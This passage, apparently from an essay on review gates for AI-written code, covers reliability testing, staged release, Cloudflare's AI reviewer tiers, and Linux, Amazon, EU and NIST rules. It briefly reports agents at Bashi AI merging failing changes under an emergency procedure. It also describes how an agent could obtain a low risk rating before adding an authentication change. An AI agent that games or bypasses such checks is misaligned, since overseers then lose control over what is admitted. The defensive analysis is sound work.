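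Littlewood and Strigini explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. After the 40th failure in one command-and-control system, the estimated time to the next failure was 289 units; after the 130th, it was 1,054. This less than fourfold improvement required nearly twelve times as much total testing time. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault.

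They conclude that combining tests with other evidence lets a team demonstrate higher reliability, but not these levels. Proof tools have improved greatly since 1993, but a team would find it just as hard to show that a specification has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

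A codebase that agents change hundreds of times a day is in a worse position, because no version runs for long. A team should therefore be suspicious of any claim that its gate admits a catastrophic mistake only once in a million changes. The team can do more by redesigning the system so that no single edit could cause a catastrophe. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, similarly argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it.

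### Evidence from a limited release

A team can admit a change gradually through a staged release. It first gives the new version to a small share of users, often 1%, and compares errors, response times and complaints with those of the old version. If the results are bad, it rolls back to the old version. If they are good, it extends the release to perhaps 10% of users and then to everyone. Each stage provides evidence of how the change behaves with real inputs and machines, which no sandbox can fully reproduce.

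Suppose an unsafe version of the $2 million change would do only $20,000 of damage at the 1% stage. If that stage revealed every serious flaw, the expected loss would be about $315, less than the $500 benefit, and the team could go ahead. But if it revealed only 80% of the serious flaws, the other 20% would reach everyone and do the full $2 million of damage. The expected loss would then be about $6,500, far more than the benefit. For staged release alone to justify this change, the first stage would have to reveal more than 99% of the serious flaws.

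Staged release works best against failures that are frequent and obvious. A crash on 1 in 1,000 uploads would almost certainly show up within 10,000 uploads, and the CrowdStrike crash would have been visible on the first machines. But the flaw in the upload function would produce no errors until someone exploited it. The harm would not be limited to the first 1% either, because one attacker in that group could overwrite a key that protects everybody.

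Rollback restores the old code, but it cannot undo data leaks, credential theft, sent emails, completed payments or injuries. It also cannot repair records that the faulty version corrupted and copied to other systems. If a change deletes a database column, the old code may not run after a rollback. The team can reduce this risk by first releasing code that ignores the column, then deleting the column weeks later. It should also test the rollback before relying on it.

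### Rules that companies and projects use

Cloudflare decides by size and location how many AI reviewers examine a change. These are its figures for about a month in March and April 2026:

| Tier | Which changes | Reviewers | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 changed lines | A coordinator and one general reviewer | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 changed lines | Four agents, including the coordinator | $0.67 |
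| Full | More than 100 lines or 50 files, or any security-sensitive file | All the specialists | $1.68 |

The first two tiers also have a limit of 20 files. Code in directories such as `auth/` and `crypto/` always gets a full review.

Under these rules, a short change such as the upload function can get too little attention. The function has fewer than ten lines, so it would go to the trivial tier unless its file name suggested security. The security reviewer would then not run, even though Cloudflare explicitly tells it to look for path traversal, the kind of flaw the function contains. A full review costs only $1.48 more on average. If an unsafe version would cost $20,000, the extra spending pays for itself if at least one in about 13,500 full reviews prevents such a loss. The fees are therefore a weak reason to skip a specialist, although false alarms and waiting time may be better ones.

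Cloudflare's system leans towards approval. A single warning does not block an otherwise clean change. A person can override the system by commenting "break glass", which happened 288 times, or in 0.6% of merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). Cloudflare does not consider the system a replacement for human review, because it is weak on architecture, effects on other systems and subtle timing bugs.

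The Linux kernel project focuses on responsibility instead. Its *AI Coding Assistants* documentation requires the person submitting an AI-written change to review all of it and take full responsibility. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. AI-written changes otherwise go through the normal development process, with no separate risk tiers.

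It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that patches written with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag. But Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer removes these tags before applying patches. A missing tag is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

Accounts differ on how Amazon responded to several outages. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in March 2026 that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It acknowledged that one outage involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, but said that none involved AI-written code.

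Other reports describe a rule that depends on which system is being changed, not on who wrote the change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a senior executive told staff Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of its retail site. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* describes this as a temporary programme. This approach fits the expected-loss rule better than requiring extra approval for all AI-written code, because a person's mistake in the checkout system would do as much harm as an AI's.

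Amazon has confirmed that it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems after a misconfigured role disrupted a cloud service in December 2025. It blamed the disruption on user error and denied that AI was the cause.

### Evidence that laws and frameworks ask for

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, though generally not a website that a company runs for itself. The Act sets requirements for whole products rather than individual code changes, but manufacturers will need records from the checks on those changes to comply. They must assess each product's security risks, test and review its security regularly, and ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also keep technical documentation that includes test reports and a list of software components. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but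 some higher-risk products need an outside assessor.

The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A change that affects the product's compliance or intended purpose can count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment, so the gate needs a way to detect such changes.

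The Secure Software Development Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations define criteria for their security checks, collect the information that shows whether software meets them, and protect that information from tampering. It also recommends reviewing the code, testing the program, recording the problems found and keeping provenance data for each release. Organisations choose the depth of each check according to risk. Neither the Act nor the framework specifies what share of flaws reviewers or scanners must catch, so a team could produce all the documents and still admit the upload flaw.

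### The cost of a strict gate

One argument for strict gates is that teams tend to overestimate the harm of delay relative to the harm of admitting a bad change. The team notices every hour that a change spends waiting, while a security hole may hurt users months later or never be discovered. Wrongly rejecting a change is also easier to correct than wrongly admitting one, because the team can admit the change later but cannot take back leaked data.

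However, delay can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw that costs users $5,000 a day, and a fix has the usual 1.57% chance of causing a $20,000 loss. Another day of checks that halves this risk would reduce the expected loss from the fix by about $157, but users would lose another $5,000. The team should release the fix after the quickest useful checks and run the rest afterwards. A good gate therefore needs an emergency route, but only a person should be able to open it, and each use should be recorded. Agents at Bashi AI merged failing changes under an emergency procedure.

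Strict requirements can also make the evidence worse. Overloaded reviewers may approve code without properly reading it, a problem Salesforce also describes. If every small edit waits two days for approval, authors have a reason to combine many edits into one large change, which is harder to review.

These arguments support strict gates for the few changes that could do serious harm and fast ones for the rest. The weak point is classification. An author who wants to avoid scrutiny could label a dangerous change as routine, and an honest author could overlook the danger, so the gate should do the classifying and apply the stricter tier when the risk is unclear. It should also reclassify the change after every edit. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a planned risk rating that runs only once and then shows how many commits have been added since. An agent could get a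 low rating for a harmless first version and add an authentication change later, so a gate that used this rating would have to treat it as expired after any new commit.

### Minimum evidence for four changes

The minimums in this table are the author's synthesis, not an industry standard. They assume that the code is AI-written, that all evidence applies to the exact version being admitted, and that the coding agent cannot alter the checks. Each row adds to the requirements in the row above. A team should require more where its systems could do more harm.

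| Change | Minimum evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction in the documentation | An automated check that only documentation changed, excluding files that agents read as instructions | A mistake does little harm and is easy to undo |
| New sorting option on an internal page | Passing regression tests, a test of the new feature that the coding agent did not write, an AI review, and a tested way to switch the feature off | Failures are likely to be visible and reversible, so human approval may cost more than it saves |
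| The file-upload function | A security scan, a fresh attack test that checks whether files outside `/srv/up` changed, a production rule that blocks such writes, and approval by someone who knows the server | An attacker chooses the input, the damage may be permanent, and the repository does not mention the private directory |
| Change to how users log in | Approval by two people, including a security specialist, hidden tests that try to get in without permission, a staged release with live monitoring, and a tested way to cancel every active login; also a proof of the access rules if they are short enough to specify and audit | One mistake could expose every account, and rolling back the code would not remove an intruder or recover stolen data |
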